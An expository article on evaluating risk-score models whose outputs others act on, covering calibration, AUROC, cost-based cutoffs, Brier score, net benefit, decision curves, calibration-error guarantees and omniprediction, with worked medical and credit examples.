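# Evaluating a model whose scores other people turn into decisions

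## Scores, cutoffs and the people who set them

A risk score is a number that a statistical or machine-learning model assigns to a case before anyone decides what to do about it. The score may estimate the chance that a borrower will default or that a tumour is malignant, or it may measure how closely two photographs of a face match. The organisation using the score acts when it passes a cutoff. Often one organisation builds the model and another picks the cutoff, which makes the two hard to test together. The builder does not know what will happen to a case with a given score, and the organisation that acts often cannot inspect the model.

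The *supplier* builds or sells the score. The *decider* sets the cutoff and acts on the result. The *person scored* usually has no say in either and bears the consequences of errors. A lender buys default-risk scores from a credit bureau and rejects applicants whose risk exceeds a limit the lender sets. A police force runs camera footage through a vendor's face-matching software and sends officers to check matches above a similarity threshold it has chosen. A team developing a chatbot uses another company's language model to grade the chatbot's answers, and releases a new version only if the grades clear a pass mark. In that case a piece of text is scored, and the chatbot's users bear the consequences of errors. The score, cutoff and action together make up a *pipeline*.

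There are good reasons to keep estimating a risk separate from setting the cutoff for acting on it. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, point out that estimating a risk is a purely statistical task, whereas acting on it depends on how someone values the possible outcomes. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, argue that the cutoff is not part of the model. Operating on a patient would typically call for a higher cutoff than ordering a scan, even if the same model supplies the risk for both. The drawback of this separation is that neither the people who build the model nor the people who set the cutoff, working alone, test what happens to the person scored.

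### Calibration and ranking ability

*Calibration* is agreement between scores and frequencies. Of the cases that a calibrated model scores at 0.2, about 20% turn out positive, meaning that the borrower defaults or the tumour is malignant. *Ranking ability*, which most of the literature calls discrimination, is how reliably positive cases score above negative ones, whether or not the scores are calibrated. It is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

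A score can be well calibrated without ranking cases well, or the other way around. If 15% of all cases are positive, a model that gives every case a score of 0.15 is perfectly calibrated but has no ranking ability. For the reverse, Petersen and colleagues imagine a model that gives every positive case a score just above 0.5 and every negative case a score just below it. The ranking is perfect, but anyone who reads the scores as probabilities will think that cases with certain outcomes could go either way.

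Real models show the same split in milder form. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British heart-risk models on 2 million patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. A buyer who compared them on ranking alone would have slightly preferred NICE Framingham, but it overestimated risk and would lead to overtreatment. At the traditional cutoff of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 would select 110.

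The problem is common in widely used software. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) compared 21 methods on 30 prediction tasks. XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, came in the upper half for ranking but failed a statistical test of calibration in 96.7% of runs. A dummy method that gives every case the overall positive rate came first on calibration and last on ranking. The test mainly compares the average score with the average outcome, so it can pass a poorly calibrated model if its errors at low and high scores cancel out.

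Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. When Manokhin applied a standard correction to XGBoost's scores, the measured miscalibration fell by about 86% and the AUROC barely moved. Such a correction needs only past scores and their outcomes, so a decider can sometimes make it without access to the model. But outcomes can be hard to get. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This kind of correction can't fix poor ranking, because it changes the scores without reordering the cases.

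### Deriving the cutoff from costs

Let *p* be the true probability that a case is positive. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive (acting on a case that should have been left alone) and C_FN for the cost of a false negative (missing a case that needed action), and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, and holding back costs *p* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

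*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right cutoff depends only on how bad a miss is for the decider relative to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the decider should set the cutoff at 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, rising to 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad.

Suppose a calibrated model scores 1,000 cases: 600 at 0.05, 300 at 0.2 and 100 at 0.6. Calibration implies 30, 60 and 60 positives in the three groups, or 150 in all, and the AUROC is 0.78. The table compares the two cutoffs with the two policies that need no model, counting the loss from one false alarm as 1.

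| Policy | Flagged | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Total cost, miss = 9 | Total cost, miss = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 0.1 | 400 | 120 | 30 | 280 | 69% | 550 | 310 |
| Cutoff 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 87% | 850 | 130 |
| Flag everyone | 1,000 | 150 | 0 | 850 | 15% | 850 | 850 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 85% | 1,350 | 150 |

The model is the same in the first two rows, but the harms are very different. Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 60 more positives and wrongly flags 240 more people. This reduces the total harm for the first decider but more than doubles it for the second. If the first decider adopts the second's cutoff, it does no better than it would by flagging everyone without using the model.

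In practice, the calculation is messier because correct decisions often cause harm too. Wynants and colleagues work through the case of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness, and put it at 95 for a missed cancer, 5 for an unnecessary operation, 15 for a cancer that doctors catch and treat, and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Missing a cancer therefore adds 80 to the harm of catching and treating it, while operating unnecessarily adds 5 to the harm of leaving a benign tumour alone. The cutoff is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

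Other doctors would weigh the same outcomes differently, and no supplier could settle that disagreement by improving the model. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced reasonable cutoffs for ADNEX from 5% to 40%. A clinician who uses the 5% cutoff accepts up to 19 unnecessary major operations for each cancer treated, compared with up to 1.5 at the 40% cutoff.

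The best cutoff can vary from case to case within one organisation. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2%. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud exceeds about 0.40, but should refuse a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 0.04, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is very probably legitimate.

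All of these calculations use the true probability, but the decider has only the score. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a treatment with a cutoff of 0.05, where the benefit of treating a sick patient is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy one. If a patient scores 0.04 and the score is exactly right, the doctor should not treat. But if the score might be somewhat too low or too high, withholding treatment risks a much larger loss than giving it, so the cautious course may be to use a lower cutoff than the formula implies. The loss from taking a faulty score at face value is called regret, and under some conditions it can be bounded in advance.

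### Three faults behind one accuracy figure

The decider discussed earlier counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If its pipeline flags only the 100 cases in the top group, it misses 90 positives, and its weighted errors total 850, when they could have totaled 550. At least three different faults could cause this.

**The score is wrong.** Suppose the model scores the three groups at 0.02, 0.08 and 0.33, but their true frequencies are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6, and the scores are just as far off on the supplier's own test data. The decider correctly sets the cutoff at 0.1 and misses the whole middle group. A calibration test by the supplier would have exposed the problem, but a ranking test would not, because the cases are still in the right order.

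**The cutoff doesn't reflect how bad each kind of error is for the decider.** The scores are now correct, at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6, but the decider has left the cutoff at 0.5, perhaps because that was the software's default. Testing the model alone would not reveal this. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* criticises a related problem, the habit of tuning new cancer-risk models to a single national referral cutoff of 3%. Cancers differ in the harms of investigation, the capacity to investigate and the benefit of early treatment, so one cutoff is unlikely to suit them all.

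**The supplier's scores and the decider's cutoff are each defensible, but the scores need converting before the cutoff is applied.** Suppose the supplier tested its model on a population in which one case in 18 is positive, and that scores of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.33 were accurate there, give or take rounding. The supplier reported its test honestly, and the decider based its cutoff of 0.1 on its own costs. But 150 in 1,000 of the decider's cases are positive, so every score is too low for them. Elkan proves that a simple conversion corrects the scores, provided that positive cases look alike in both populations and negative cases do too. The odds of a positive are three times as high in the decider's population, so the decider should triple the odds behind each score. A score of 0.33 (odds of one to two) becomes 0.6 (odds of three to two). The conversion requires the positive rate from both populations,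 and each party may know only its own.

Each of the three faulty pipelines needs a different remedy, and a different party is best placed to apply it. Courts have divided responsibility between suppliers and deciders in more than one way. All three pipelines classify 870 of the 1,000 cases correctly, so their accuracy of 87% can't be used to tell them apart. Judged by accuracy, they also look better than the sound pipeline, which scores 69%.

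Accuracy counts every error the same. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to ranking them by the total harm from their errors when false positives and false negatives are equally bad for the decision-maker. A supplier also has to choose a cutoff before it can compute accuracy. If it doesn't know the customer's cutoff, it will probably use 0.5, and the resulting accuracy then describes a decision the customer may never make. Even so, in a survey of papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences, Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, where more than half of the papers used it.

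Accuracy can fall even when a change to a model's scores leads to better decisions, as happened with ADNEX. In the 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, the model underestimated risk in a new group of 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer, 23% more than the scores implied. The researchers recalibrated the scores and kept the cutoff at 10%. The AUROC necessarily stayed at 0.911, but accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. The corrected scores caught about 13 more cancers and wrongly flagged about 105 more women. A 10% cutoff implies that catching one cancer is worth nine false alarms, so the 13 cancers were worth 117 false alarms, slightly more than the 105 added. Accuracy fell because it gives a caught cancer and a false alarm equal weight.

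A supplier can do better by reporting calibration and ranking ability separately and, as Wynants and colleagues recommend, by showing results at several cutoffs. In their table for ADNEX, a 6% cutoff catches 98% of cancers and correctly clears 61% of benign tumours, while a 50% cutoff catches 76% and clears 90%. A hospital can find the row that matches how it weighs missed cancers against false alarms. Proper scoring rules, under which forecasters minimise their average penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe, can condense such a table into a single number. But if the hospital's patients differ from those in the supplier's test, its results may differ from those in the table.

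## Measuring a score across a range of cutoffs

A supplier that doesn't know which cutoffs its customers use can test its model at many cutoffs and average the results. Flores and colleagues argue that researchers should normally evaluate models this way when decisions have different consequences for different users, but rarely do. Their 2025 proposal combines an old result about penalties for forecasts with a method for restricting the average to cutoffs that someone might plausibly use.

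### What researchers report

The right measure depends partly on whether the decider has a quota. A clinic with 50 free appointments should offer them to the 50 patients with the highest scores, provided that at least 50 would benefit. Because the number of places is fixed, each extra positive among those chosen means one fewer false positive and one fewer false negative. The best model is therefore the one that puts the most positives in the top 50, regardless of how harmful each type of error is. Only the ranking matters, and the AUROC is a reasonable summary for a supplier whose customers have different numbers of places. A doctor deciding whether to recommend a drug usually has no quota. If everyone agrees on how harmful each type of error is, one cutoff is enough to test a model for that decision. Otherwise, an average over cutoffs makes more sense.

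The conference survey by Flores and colleagues shows which measures researchers use. It covered 2,610 papers from ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked out the papers with yes-or-no classifiers and recorded the measures they used. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of these papers at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT. At CHIL, AUROC was the most common measure, appearing in 78.8% of them, while accuracy appeared in 33.6%. The two measures that average over cutoffs without a quota were much rarer. Fewer than 15% of papers at each conference used the Brier score or mean squared error, and fewer than 5% used log loss.

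The researchers checked a handful of papers by hand, and the checks supported the counts for accuracy and the AUROC. It is harder to establish whether the papers used the wrong measures, because that depends on how many concerned decisions with a quota. A stronger language model classified very few papers as concerning such decisions, but the researchers left this result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning.

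### The Brier score as an average over cutoffs

A decider's best cutoff is the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative. If we scale the two losses to add up to 1, a decider with cutoff *t* assigns a loss of *t* to a false positive and 1 − *t* to a false negative. For a single case with score *p* and outcome *y*, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, we can then add up the losses of deciders at every cutoff from 0 to 1.

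If the case is positive, only deciders with cutoffs above *p* miss it. Their charges come to

∫ from *p* to 1 of (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *p*)² / 2.

If the case is negative, only deciders with cutoffs up to *p* flag it, and their charges come to

∫ from 0 to *p* of *t* d*t* = *p*² / 2.

Doubling either result gives (*y* − *p*)². The average of this quantity over all cases is the *Brier score*, which dates from 1950 and began as a way to check weather forecasts. Lower is better. A positive case with a score of 0.6 adds 0.16, all of it from deciders whose cutoffs are above 0.6. (Flores and colleagues leave out the doubling when they state the theorem but include it in their proof. It makes no difference to which model wins.)

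*Log loss*, the other common penalty, comes from the same sum with each term multiplied by 1 / (*t*(1 − *t*)). The integrals give −ln *p* for a positive case and −ln(1 − *p*) for a negative one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) credits the general result to Mark Schervish, who showed in 1989 that every sufficiently regular proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum of this kind, and that every such sum is proper.

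Choosing a scoring rule therefore means assuming something about which cutoffs deciders use. The Brier score weights every cutoff equally, so the range from 0.1 to 0.5 counts more than four times as much as the range from 0.01 to 0.1. Under log loss, the lower range counts slightly more than the upper one. Neither assumption fits many real groups of customers. For example, about 65% of the Brier score's weight falls outside the range of 0.05 to 0.4 that clinicians considered reasonable for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model.

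### Net benefit and a comparison of two models

A decider who knows its own cutoff doesn't need an average. It can use *net benefit*, which for *n* cases with TP true positives and FP false positives is

TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The last factor is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. At a cutoff of 0.1 it is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Net benefit is measured in true positives per case, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 positives in every 100 cases with no false positives. Flagging no one always has a net benefit of zero.

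A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the cutoff, with lines for flagging everyone and flagging no one. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) use an invented study of men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer. Of these men, 10% have a high-grade tumour. The curve stops at 20% because they think no patient or doctor could reasonably demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. At a 10% cutoff, using their model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers. Below 2% or 3%, doctors would do better to biopsy everyone.

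Decision curves can cross, and then which model is best depends on the user's cutoff. Model A, from the earlier worked example, scores 600 cases at 0.05, 300 at 0.2 and 100 at 0.6. Model B scores 500 of the same cases at 0.02 and the other 500 at 0.28. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so B's groups contain 10 and 140 positives, the same total of 150 as A's. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 cases.

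| Cutoff | Model A | Model B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 123.7 | 128.9 | 123.7 |
| 0.1 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |
| 0.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | −62.5 |
| 0.3 | 42.9 | 0.0 | −214.3 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 | −700.0 |

At a cutoff of 0.1, B flags 500 cases. It catches 140 positives and raises 360 false alarms, which offset 40 of those positives. B catches 20 more positives than A but raises 80 more false alarms. B is better at every cutoff between 0.02 and 0.2, and A is better between 0.2 and 0.6. At other cutoffs they tie, because both flag everyone or both flag no one.

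The overall measures all favour A, which has a lower Brier score than B (0.1005 against 0.1106), a lower log loss (0.337 against 0.345) and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.75). A buyer with a cutoff of 0.1 who chose by any of these measures would pick the wrong model and lose the equivalent of 11 true positives per 1,000 cases. An average can hide such a loss, unlike a guarantee that holds for every decider.

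### Narrowing the range

If a supplier knows that its customers' cutoffs lie between *a* and *b*, it can average over that range alone. Flores and colleagues show that this takes only a small change to the Brier score. The supplier first raises every score below *a* to *a* and lowers every score above *b* to *b*, which gives each case an adjusted score *q*. Each positive case contributes (1 − *q*)² − (1 − *b*)², and each negative case contributes *q*² − *a*². The supplier averages these contributions over all the cases and divides by *b* − *a*.

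For cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.2, the result is 0.1225 for A and 0.1075 for B, so B is now better. The restricted score is still a proper scoring rule, but it does not penalize confusing a risk of 0.001 with one of 0.04, because nobody with a cutoff in this range would act on either.

Flores and colleagues tried this on models of breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but recommended cutoffs vary from 1.66% to 3%. They compared two existing logistic regression models with two versions of XGBoost, one of which they had adjusted towards a 2% cutoff. The adjusted version had the worst Brier score over all cutoffs, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But it was the best between 1.66% and 3%, where its restricted Brier score was about 18% lower than the rest. Moderate changes to those two limits didn't alter that result.

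A supplier with more detailed knowledge could give some cutoffs more weight than others. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) replaces the equal weights with any chosen distribution. If everyone thought a miss was seven times as bad as a false alarm, all the weight would go on a cutoff of 0.125. Flores and colleagues reply that experts can usually name the lowest and highest plausible cutoffs, but would struggle to say how tightly opinions cluster between them. An interval is easier to defend, but it ignores anything the supplier knows about where customers cluster within it.

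### The objection from clinical usefulness

The proposal responds to an earlier criticism of the Brier score. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) describes a surgeon who tests whether a cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes. The cancer has spread in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but missing the spread leads to a recurrence. One test detects the spread in 95% of the patients who have it and correctly rules it out in 50% of the others. A second test detects it in 50% and correctly rules it out in 95%.

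The surgeon should prefer the first test, because its net benefit at a 5% cutoff is 0.169, compared with 0.098 for the second. But if a positive result counts as a score of 1 and a negative result as 0, the first test has a worse Brier score (0.41) than the second (0.14). The second test also has the better Brier score if each result is converted to the probability of disease it implies. Removing everyone's nodes has an even worse Brier score, 0.80, but a higher net benefit at 5% than the second test.

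Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide whether a clinic should adopt a test, but they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. They acknowledge that they didn't examine versions of the score that take costs into account.

Flores and colleagues accept that averaging over every cutoff causes the problem, and rerun the comparison for cutoffs from 5% to 20%. The sensitive test now scores 0.12 and the specific one 0.18, which puts them in the right order. The restricted scores rank the eight options in almost the same order as net benefit at a 5% cutoff. The exception is treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

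In the rerun, though, the model labelled as well calibrated has a worse Brier score (0.17) than one labelled as underestimating risk (0.15). The two models rank patients identically, so a well-calibrated model couldn't score worse except by a tiny sampling error. Assel and colleagues reported 0.139 for their calibrated model, so the rerun evidently didn't reproduce the original models exactly. The results for the two tests don't depend on those models and are easy to confirm by hand.

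Researchers still disagree about whether to average at all. Supporters of decision curves have generally preferred to inspect the curve. Flores and colleagues agree that a plain average of net benefit is hard to interpret, because a true positive always counts as 1. Suppose patients agree about how bad an untreated cancer is but differ over the side effects of treatment. Those who mind the side effects more also gain less from being treated correctly, so a true positive should be worth less to them. The Brier score accounts for this by setting the harm of an untreated case at 1 and the harm of treatment at *t*, so the net harm of a miss is 1 − *t*.

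The choice of unit affects how much weight errors get at each cutoff. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which demonstrates its method on screening for opioid misuse, adds up net benefit over cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.50. Errors at the top of that range, relative to errors at the bottom, get 1.9 times as much weight as they would in a Brier score restricted to the same range. A weakness of the Brier version is that it assumes treatment costs the same whether or not the patient is ill.

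Averages are most useful to a supplier with many customers, or to a decision-maker who is unsure how much harm each kind of error does and finds that the curves cross. For anyone who can settle on a cutoff, the net benefit at that cutoff is a better measure. The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues reviews 32 measures for medical models. Its list of essentials includes a decision curve, the AUROC, a calibration plot and a plot of the scores for each outcome, but not the Brier score.

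### What the AUROC leaves out

Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though doctors who relied on the new scores would advise against advanced surgery for women who almost certainly had cancer. They add that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because it does not measure how harmful errors are.

In 2009 the statistician David Hand showed that a calibrated model's AUROC can also be written as an average over cutoffs, but the weights come from the model's own scores. A's AUROC therefore reflects the losses from errors at cutoffs of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6, in proportion to the number of cases with each score, while B's reflects those at 0.02 and 0.28 equally. Comparing the two AUROCs means judging each model by a different set of imaginary deciders, none of whom has a cutoff of 0.1 or 0.5.

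A high AUROC for one group can also hide poor calibration. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, examined predictions of death in intensive care. The scores for African American patients had a noticeably better AUROC than those for Caucasian patients but were badly miscalibrated, while the scores for Caucasian patients were almost perfectly calibrated. The researchers could compare the two effects in the same unit because log loss can be split into a part for calibration and a part for how well the model separates cases. The sample was too small to show whether the pattern holds more widely.

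Some measures that do use a cutoff are no better for choosing a medical test. The F1 score, common in machine learning, combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positives that the model flags. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) compares tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have. A test that detects 60% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy patients has an F1 of 60%, while one that detects 99% and clears 47% has an F1 of 48%. Yet at a 10% cutoff the second test has the higher net benefit, 0.151 compared with 0.111 for the first, which is no better than giving everyone a biopsy. Analysts can adjust the F score to put more weight on detecting positives, but Assel and Vickers found that a weight that ranked the tests correctly at one disease rate could rank them wrongly at another.

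### When the population changes

Even a well-chosen average describes only the population in the test. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of three populations, each with half its cases positive. If everyone's true risk is 50%, a perfect model has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it scores about 0.17, and if every risk is either 0 or 1, it scores 0. A buyer therefore can't compare Brier scores that two suppliers obtained from different populations, even if the positive rates match.

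Sometimes a supplier knows how serious each kind of error is but not how common positives will be where customers use the model. It can treat this as uncertainty about the cutoff. In the earlier example, positives were more common among the decider's cases than in the supplier's test, so the decider needed to triple the odds behind each score. It could make the same decisions by leaving the scores alone and lowering its cutoff from 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) to about 0.036 (odds of 1 to 27). A range of possible positive rates therefore corresponds to a range of cutoffs on the original score.

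Flores, Smith and colleagues use this to adapt log loss. The user supplies the relative cost of errors and the lowest and highest plausible positive rates, and the formula returns the average net benefit over that range. They space the rates evenly in log odds, so for a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls on rates below 1 in 1,000. Like the earlier conversion, the method requires positives and negatives to keep the same characteristics as their proportions change. It also becomes much harder to compute and interpret if the costs are uncertain too.

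### What recalibration can recover

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, divide a decider's regret into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that it can't. This division helps in judging whether a poor result at a given cutoff is worth trying to repair. Miscalibration causes a loss only when it puts a score on the wrong side of the cutoff. The expected loss per case is then the distance between the true frequency and the cutoff, multiplied by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative.

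In the earlier faulty-score example, 300 cases with a true frequency of 0.2 were scored 0.08, which put them below the cutoff of 0.1. With losses of 9 and 1 for the two kinds of error, this added a loss of (0.2 − 0.1) × 10 = 1 per case, or 300 in all. That accounts for the whole gap between the faulty pipeline and the sound one. The other scores were also wrong, but they added no loss because they were on the correct side of the cutoff. The decider could have avoided the added loss by recalibrating the scores or by moving its cutoff below 0.08. The two remedies work equally well if a higher score never means a lower risk.

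The other part of the regret arises when cases with different risks share a score. Suppose the 500 cases that B scores at 0.28 consist of 400 with a risk of 0.2 and 100 with a risk of 0.6. Their average risk is 0.28, so B is still perfectly calibrated and recalibration would change nothing. A decider with a cutoff of 0.1 loses nothing, because it should act on all 500 cases and does. A decider with a cutoff of 0.5 should act on the 100 higher-risk cases but acts on none, and so forgoes a net benefit of 20 per 1,000 cases.

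In practice nobody sees the individual risks, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues can limit the loss from estimates of their average *m* and variance *V* among cases with the same score. The loss per case is at most

½ × (C_FP + C_FN) × (√(*V* + (*m* − *t*)²) − |*m* − *t*|),

where C_FP and C_FN are again the costs of the two errors. For B's upper group, with a cutoff of 0.5 and each error costing 1, the limit comes to 26 for the 500 cases, compared with the true loss of 20. The corresponding lower limit is zero, so the estimates alone wouldn't prove that the decider was losing anything. The potential loss is greatest when the average risk is close to the cutoff.

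The researchers tested their estimates on hate-speech detection, using 6 pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 cutoffs from 0.01 to 0.99. Their estimate of the first part of the regret explained 88% of the variation in how much a standard recalibration improved decisions. Their estimate of the total explained 83% of the variation in the gains from fine-tuning, which retrains part of the model. The Brier score, the AUROC and the usual measures of calibration error each explained 20% or less. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than the standard one. Methods that also used the text, such as fine-tuning, produced larger gains, but a decider who receives only the scores can't use these methods.

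## Guarantees for users whose cutoffs are unknown

A supplier that knows how well calibrated its score is can guarantee a limit on how much any customer can lose by taking the score at face value. This is a stronger guarantee than an average over cutoffs.

### Why calibration protects every decider

Suppose a model gives the score *p* to a group of cases, a fraction *q* of which are actually positive. A user with cutoff *t* makes the wrong choice about them only if *t* lies between *p* and *q*. If the losses from a false positive and a miss are scaled to add up to 1, as before, the wrong choice increases the average loss per case by |*t* − *q*|. This increase is at most |*p* − *q*| because *t* lies between *p* and *q*.

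The *expected calibration error* is the average of |*p* − *q*| over all cases. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a decider's average regret cannot exceed this error at any cutoff from 0 to 1.

Suppose a fifth of all cases score 0.12 but only 8% of them are positive, and the other scores are correct. A decider with a cutoff of 0.10 acts on the whole group when it should act on none. It loses 0.02 per case in the group, or 0.004 averaged over all cases. A decider with a cutoff of 0.30 correctly doesn't act on the group and loses nothing. The group contributes 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 to the expected calibration error, and only a decider whose cutoff is exactly 0.12 would lose that much.

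The limit often overstates the possible loss when several scores are faulty. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a model that scores half its cases at 0.4 and half at 0.6, when the true rates are 0.2 and 0.8. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but someone using a cutoff of 0.5 would make the same choices if they knew the true rates. A cutoff can fall between the score and the true rate for only one half of the cases, so nobody choosing by a cutoff can lose more than 0.1.

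### Predicting losses with threshold calibration

A decider may also want to know in advance how much loss its errors will cause. This is easy with calibrated scores for a yes-or-no outcome, because the scores of the cases the decider doesn't act on add up to the expected number of misses. Estimating the loss is harder when the model forecasts a quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. A hospital might book a new patient whenever the forecast gives a high enough probability that the current patient will leave within three days.

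The usual calibration test for such forecasts pools all patients. A tenth of stays should be shorter than the forecast's 10th percentile, half should be shorter than its median, and so on. A model can pass even if its forecasts are too short for the patients the hospital expects to leave soon and too long for the rest. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stricter test called *threshold calibration*. It requires the percentages to be right separately for the cases on each side of the decider's line, whatever number of days and probability the decider uses to set that line.

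They prove that this is exactly the condition under which every such decider can predict its average loss correctly, whatever loss it assigns to each kind of error. The rule with the lowest predicted loss then also has the lowest actual loss of any rule of this kind. Their algorithm meets the condition by repeatedly finding the line where calibration is worst and recalibrating the cases on each side.

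The researchers tested the method on intensive-care records, with 2,500 simulated hospitals that differed in their limits on length of stay and in the losses they assigned to errors. Threshold calibration narrowed the gap between predicted and actual losses more than the alternatives did, and the decisions were about as good as before or better. The researchers also forecast regional wealth from satellite images, as an agency might do to direct aid to poor areas. In both tests, a still stricter form of calibration increased both the gap and the losses when they applied it to a more flexible model, although in theory it should have closed the gap. This was probably because too few cases had similar forecasts to learn from.

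### U-calibration and calibration decision loss

Regret depends on what the decider would have done without the score, such as acting on the overall positive rate. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) define the *U-calibration error* as the most that any decider with limited stakes would lose by trusting the forecasts instead of that rate.

A good Brier score doesn't keep this error low. In their example, half of all events happen, and a forecaster who always says 0 or 1 is right 80% of the time. The Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5. But a decider with a cutoff of 0.1 loses 0.9 from each miss and 0.1 from each false alarm, so it loses 0.10 per event on average if it follows the forecasts. It would lose only 0.05 if it acted every time. Kleinberg and colleagues show that any single bounded scoring rule can fail in a similar way, whereas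 a low calibration error protects every decider.

Zero U-calibration error guarantees only that no decider would do better by using the overall rate instead of the model's scores. Suppose a model scores 0.25 for events that never happen and 0.75 for events that always do, and the overall rate is 0.5. Its U-calibration error is zero, but a decider with a cutoff of 0.2 acts on every event, even though it could have learned from past outcomes to ignore the ones scored 0.25.

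Hu and Wu's *calibration decision loss* is the most any decision-maker could gain from learning how often the outcome actually occurs at each score, when payoffs range from 0 to 1. It covers decisions with any number of options, but it is never more than twice the loss at the worst single cutoff.

Calibration decision loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. The upper bound has a factor of two because each type of decision error can cost up to 1, so the two costs can add up to 2. The loss can be much smaller than the calibration error. Suppose a model uses the scores 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 equally often, and the true rate for each score is 0.04 higher. The expected calibration error is 0.04, but any cutoff falls between the score and the true rate for at most one of the ten scores, so someone who decides by a cutoff loses at most 0.004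 per case.

This difference matters when a forecaster makes predictions one at a time and sees each outcome before making the next. Hu and Wu give a method whose calibration decision loss shrinks almost in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* forecasts, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. No method can reduce expected calibration error that quickly.

### Omniprediction

A decider might do better still with a different model, trained for its own costs. *Omniprediction*, an idea from 2022, means training one model that serves every decider almost as well as the best model for that decider in a chosen class, such as all logistic regressions on the same inputs. Each decider applies its own cutoff to the shared score, without retraining the model.

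Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) explain why such a guarantee is possible in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*. Their argument compares the real world with an imaginary one in which a coin weighted by the model's score decides each outcome. The score is exactly right in the imaginary world, so no rival model can do better there. If the average loss from using each model differs by at most ε between the two worlds, the rival can beat the model by at most 2ε in the real one. The model's loss is nearly the same in both worlds if its errors average out on each side of every cutoff, which is a weaker requirement than full calibration. The rival's loss is nearly the same in both if the model's errors are unrelated to the rival's predictions.

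Early methods needed a lot of data. With one from 2023, halving ε could multiply the number of cases required by 1,024, compared with 4 when training a model for a single decider. Okoroafor and colleagues reduced the requirement to roughly the amount needed for a single decider, but their model gave randomised scores.

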